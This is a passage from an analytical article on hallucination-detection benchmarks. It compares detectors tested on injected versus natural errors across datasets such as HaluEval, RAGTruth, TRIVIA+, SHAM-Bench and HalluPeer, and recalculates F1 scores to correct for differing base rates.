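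4. If any sentence was contradicted or not mentioned, the whole answer counted as hallucinated.

This produced 3,224 answers, of which 1,123 (35%) are hallucinated. The models made these errors unprompted, but the selection in the first step makes TRIVIA+ partly semi-natural. To check whether the selection favoured errors that are easy to detect, the team compared answers with almost no word overlap to answers with slightly more. Detectors did about equally well on both. But all of these answers had passed the filter, so the comparison gives little evidence about the discarded ones.

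Labelling was difficult even for trained people. Each of the 18 annotators was correct about 77% of the time on average, and when two of them agreed, they were correct 89% of the time. The team therefore collected up to six labels per sentence for the first third of the data. It then dropped several weak annotators and had three people label each remaining answer. Agreement was still moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46. Some of the final labels are probably wrong, which would lower even a perfect detector's score by a few points.

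### The fall in F1

The same kinds of detector were run on HaluEval's questions and on three sets of natural errors: RAGTruth, Dolly and TRIVIA+. RAGTruth contains six models' answers to questions about web passages, and annotators marked the unsupported words in those answers. Dolly is similar but has only 100 answers.

The LLM judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the fine-tuned detector was Mistral-7B. Both are long out of date, so the differences between test sets are more informative than the scores themselves. "Hallucinated" is the positive class.

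| Test set | Errors | F1 of LLM judge | F1 of fine-tuned detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Injected | 0.825 | 0.996 |
| RAGTruth | Natural | 0.617 | 0.671 |
| Dolly | Natural | 0.651 | – |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 0.694 | 0.663 |

The team concludes that injected hallucinations are easier to detect than natural ones and make for "deceptive benchmarks". But hallucinations are rarer in all three sets of natural errors, which also lowers F1.

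### Correcting for the base rate

A reader can work out the base rate of each test from the published accuracy *A*, precision *P* and recall *R*. If a share *p* of the answers is hallucinated, the detector misses (1 − R)p of all answers. It correctly flags Rp, and since a share P of its flags is correct, it also raises Rp(1/P − 1) false alarms. Misses and false alarms together make up all its mistakes:

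1 − A = p × [(1 − R) + R(1/P − 1)]

Solving for the base rate gives

p = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1/P − 1)]

On RAGTruth, the judge had an accuracy of 0.806, a precision of 0.482 and a recall of 0.856. These scores imply that the share of unsupported answers, p, is 0.194 / 1.064, or 18.2%. The fine-tuned detector's scores give 18.3%. The team's overview of the datasets lists 29.1% for RAGTruth, which does not fit the test scores. The false alarm rate is the number of false alarms as a share of all answers, divided by the share of supported answers, 1 − p.

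| Detector | Test set | Base rate | Hallucinations caught | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | HaluEval | 50% | 87% | 24% | 81.5% |
| LLM judge | RAGTruth | 18% | 86% | 21% | 82.5% |
| LLM judge | Dolly | 43% | 66% | 27% | 69.2% |
| LLM judge | TRIVIA+ | 35% | 82% | 29% | 76.6% |
| Fine-tuned | HaluEval | 50% | 99% | 0.1% | 99.6% |
| Fine-tuned | RAGTruth | 18% | 70% | 9% | 80.7% |
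| Fine-tuned | TRIVIA+ | 35% | 77% | 30% | 73.8% |

The judge did as well on RAGTruth's natural errors as on HaluEval's injected ones. With equal numbers of hallucinated and supported answers, its F1 on RAGTruth would have been 0.83 instead of 0.617. Its balanced accuracy was about five points lower on TRIVIA+, where the sources are longer and some labels are doubtful. It was 12 points lower on Dolly, but with only 100 answers, the margin of error is about nine points.

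The fine-tuned detector scored 19 points lower on RAGTruth and 26 points lower on TRIVIA+ than on HaluEval, and the base rate cannot explain the drop. It led the judge by 18 points on HaluEval but trailed it by two or three points on natural errors. A different threshold might have closed that gap, but not restored the 18-point lead. Choosing the fine-tuned detector for its HaluEval score would therefore have brought little or no benefit on natural errors.

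### The same problem in an older dataset

The base rate also distorts an earlier comparison by Luo, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *HalluDial*, a large set of conversations. Five models replied to users based on a given text, and GPT-4 labelled 24% of these replies as hallucinated. Luo and colleagues also had GPT-4 write false replies, and combined these with correct ones to form an "induced" set in which 67% of replies are hallucinated.

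Luo and colleagues report that most models did better on the induced errors. The Llama 2 models illustrate why accuracy is a poor basis for this claim:

| Model | Accuracy, spontaneous errors | Accuracy, induced errors | Balanced accuracy, spontaneous | Balanced accuracy, induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.8% | 66.8% | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 27.7% | 67.1% | 49.7% | 50.4% |
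| Llama-2-70B | 58.0% | 63.8% | 56.7% | 53.6% |

Llama-2-7B labeled nearly every reply as hallucinated, so its accuracy was close to the share of hallucinated replies in each set. The largest model's accuracy was six points higher on the induced errors than on the natural ones, but its balanced accuracy was three points lower.

Another weakness of the spontaneous set is that its labels come from a language model. When the TRIVIA+ team gave its judge three worked examples in the prompt, the judge's accuracy was 73.8% against human labels but 93.0% against another LLM judge's labels. The two judges made many of the same mistakes, and the second comparison counted these as correct. Language models also labeled LongNovel's natural errors, so those labels could have the same problem.

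### What the fine-tuned detector may have learned

A balanced accuracy of 99.6% on HaluEval is suspiciously high, because some of the answers the dataset labels false are probably true by accident. If even 1% of the labels were wrong, a detector that judged only whether the source supports an answer could match at most about 99% of them. To match more, it would have to recognise how the answers were made.

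Answer length is one possible clue, since HaluEval's false answers tend to be longer than its correct ones. TRIVIA+ also plots vectors of the items produced by an NLI model. HaluEval's hallucinated items formed visibly separate groups, while those in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ were mixed in with the supported ones. The plot doesn't show which features separate HaluEval's items, but it is consistent with injected answers differing from correct ones in ways other than being false.

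The gap may have other causes. HaluEval has 20,000 question items and TRIVIA+ only 3,224 answers, so the HaluEval detector probably had far more examples to learn from. The team trained a separate detector for each dataset, so the results show that HaluEval's errors are easy to learn, but not how well a detector trained on HaluEval would find natural errors.

### Longer sources and rarer errors

Every detector had a lower F1 on TRIVIA+ when the source exceeded 5,000 characters, or about two pages of the harbour report. But hallucinations were also rarer in answers about longer sources, making up 40.0% of answers for sources under 1,000 characters, 36.6% for medium-length sources and 27.8% for long ones.

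To separate the two effects, suppose each detector's recall and false alarm rate were the same at every length. Its F1 would then change only because of the base rate. The last column below shows how far F1 would fall in that case. SelfCheckGPT, the third detector, has a model answer the question three more times and flags the original answer if it conflicts with the new ones.

| Detector | F1, under 1,000 characters | F1, over 5,000 characters | Fall | Fall expected from the base rate alone |
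|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.712 | 0.621 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.725 | 0.504 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.739 | 0.508 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

The base rate accounts for the entire drop in the judge's score, so these figures are no evidence that the judge had trouble with longer sources. The other two detectors' scores fell by more than twice as much as the base rate would lead us to expect. The fine-tuned detector was at a disadvantage because the team left out the longest 16% of the training items. These comparisons are approximate because the base rates come from the full dataset and only about 200 of the 645 test answers have long sources.

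Some detectors could not process the longest sources. ReDeEP, which uses signals from inside a Llama 2 model, ran out of memory on 14% to 22% of the TRIVIA+ answers, depending on model size. The team gave those answers a neutral score. With the smaller model, ReDeEP's AUROC was 0.74 on RAGTruth and 0.59 on TRIVIA+.

### Detectors on unfamiliar natural errors

A more direct test is to train one detector on injected errors and another on natural ones, then evaluate both on natural errors from elsewhere. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) provides most of what this requires. It combines 6,461 texts from six datasets in which people marked the hallucinated words, and measures how closely each detector's marks match theirs.

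One detector, FAVA, was trained on passages with injected errors, and another was trained on about 18,000 human-labelled examples from RAGTruth. A third was GPT-5-mini, which was given a prompt but no special training.

| Test set | Trained on natural errors (RAGTruth) | Trained on injected errors (FAVA) | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, questions | 0.865 | 0.695 | 0.603 |
| FaithBench, summaries | 0.323 | 0.310 | 0.387 |
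| Zhou, summaries by older models | 0.357 | 0.228 | 0.514 |
| FAVABench, answers | 0.327 | 0.235 | 0.260 |
| Mu-SHROOM, answers | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.642 |
| HalluEntity, biographies | 0.354 | 0.244 | 0.525 |
| Zhou, translations | 0.398 | 0.411 | 0.435 |

On the six sets from outside RAGTruth, the detector trained on natural errors has an average F1 of 0.37, compared with 0.32 for FAVA. The kind of training data may explain only part of this small difference, because the detector has 13 billion parameters and FAVA has 7 billion. Training on natural errors gave a large improvement mainly on RAGTruth itself. GPT-5-mini averaged 0.46 without training on either kind of error.

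FAVA's score of 0.695 on RAGTruth's questions is doubtful evidence of successful transfer because of how the score is calculated. Huang and Lane average the scores of individual texts, and a text without errors seems to count as fully correct if the detector marks nothing. About 82% of the answers to these questions contain no error, so a detector that never marked anything would then score about 0.82.

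Huang and Lane attribute much of the poor transfer to the base rate of hallucinations in the training data. PsiloQA's detector learned from data in which 96% of the examples contain a hallucination, and it marked far too much text as hallucinated on RAGTruth, where its F1 on questions was 0.072. The RAGTruth detector learned from texts with few hallucinated words and marked too little elsewhere. A detector can therefore transfer badly even if every error in its training data is natural.

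### Twenty errors in real peer reviews

*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao et al., 2026) provides evidence that training on injected errors can work. It uses reviews of papers submitted to the machine learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. The submitted paper is the source and the review is the hypothesis. Qwen3-32B rewrote review sentences, each according to one of 205 instructions, such as changing the year of a citation. A second prompt discarded rewrites that meant the same as the original sentence. This check did not use the submitted paper, so some of the remaining rewrites may be true.

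Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on ICLR reviews with injected errors. On NeurIPS reviews, the fine-tuned model flagged 85% of those with injected errors and about 13% of the unaltered ones.

For a test on natural errors, two experts compared 1,161 real NeurIPS reviews with the papers, without seeing any detector's output. They found hallucinations in 20 reviews, or 1.7%. The table counts whole reviews.

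| Detector | Hallucinated reviews found (of 20) | False alarms (of 1,141) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on injected errors | 20 | 252 (22.1%) | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, not fine-tuned | 19 | 337 (29.5%) | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 | 376 (33.0%) | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 3 (0.3%) | 85.0% |

The fine-tuned detector's balanced accuracy was 89% on the real reviews and 86% on the injected errors, so it did not depend entirely on features specific to injected text. Lin and colleagues also tested it on errors that Mistral and Llama models had injected, and its F1 changed by no more than about two points. The detector had therefore not just learned patterns specific to the model that wrote the errors in its training data.

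The trained model found all 20 errors, only one more than it found before training. With so few errors, its true detection rate could be as low as 83%. Training more clearly reduced false alarms, which fell by a quarter, from 337 to 252.

Precision was 87% on the injected set, where half the reviews are hallucinated, and 7.4% on the real reviews, where 1.7% are. Most of that drop comes from the difference in base rate. With the same recall and false alarm rate as in the injected test, precision at a 1.7% base rate would be about 10%. In a separate check of 200 flagged cases from a larger set of NeurIPS reviews, experts confirmed only 11, or 5.5%.

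Such a detector could still be useful as a first filter, since someone would have to read 272 reviews instead of 1,161. In some of the false alarms, the reviewer had repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper. Claude Opus 4.7 had no training on HalluPeer. It missed three errors but raised only three false alarms, which is a better result for most purposes.

These errors also differ from the natural hallucinations elsewhere in this comparison because Lin and colleagues attribute them to human reviewers, though they do not report checking whether any of the reviewers had used a language model. The result is evidence that a detector can transfer from injected errors to accidental ones, but it does not directly show that the detector would catch accidental errors made by models.

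### Why researchers still inject errors

Natural errors can take a lot of expert time to collect. At the rate found in the NeurIPS reviews, experts would have to compare about 58,000 reviews with their papers to find 1,000 hallucinated reviews. Lin and colleagues say they used injection because natural errors are scarce and recognising them takes expertise.

With injection, the builder also knows where the error is and what kind it is supposed to be. People often disagree about natural errors, as the TRIVIA+ labels show. Huang and Lane used GPT-5.4 to classify why GPT-5-mini had entirely missed 2,524 marked hallucinations. GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of the misses to mistakes in the human labels. No person checked this classification, so the figure is uncertain, but labels on natural errors need checking too.

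Injecting errors also lets test builders make as many of each kind as a comparison requires. In the TRIVIA+ test set, by contrast, the published percentages are consistent with 197 answers that contradict the source and only 27 whose worst fault is a claim the source doesn't mention. The judge caught 83% of the contradictions and 74% of the unmentioned claims, but with only 27 answers in the smaller group, that difference could easily be due to chance.
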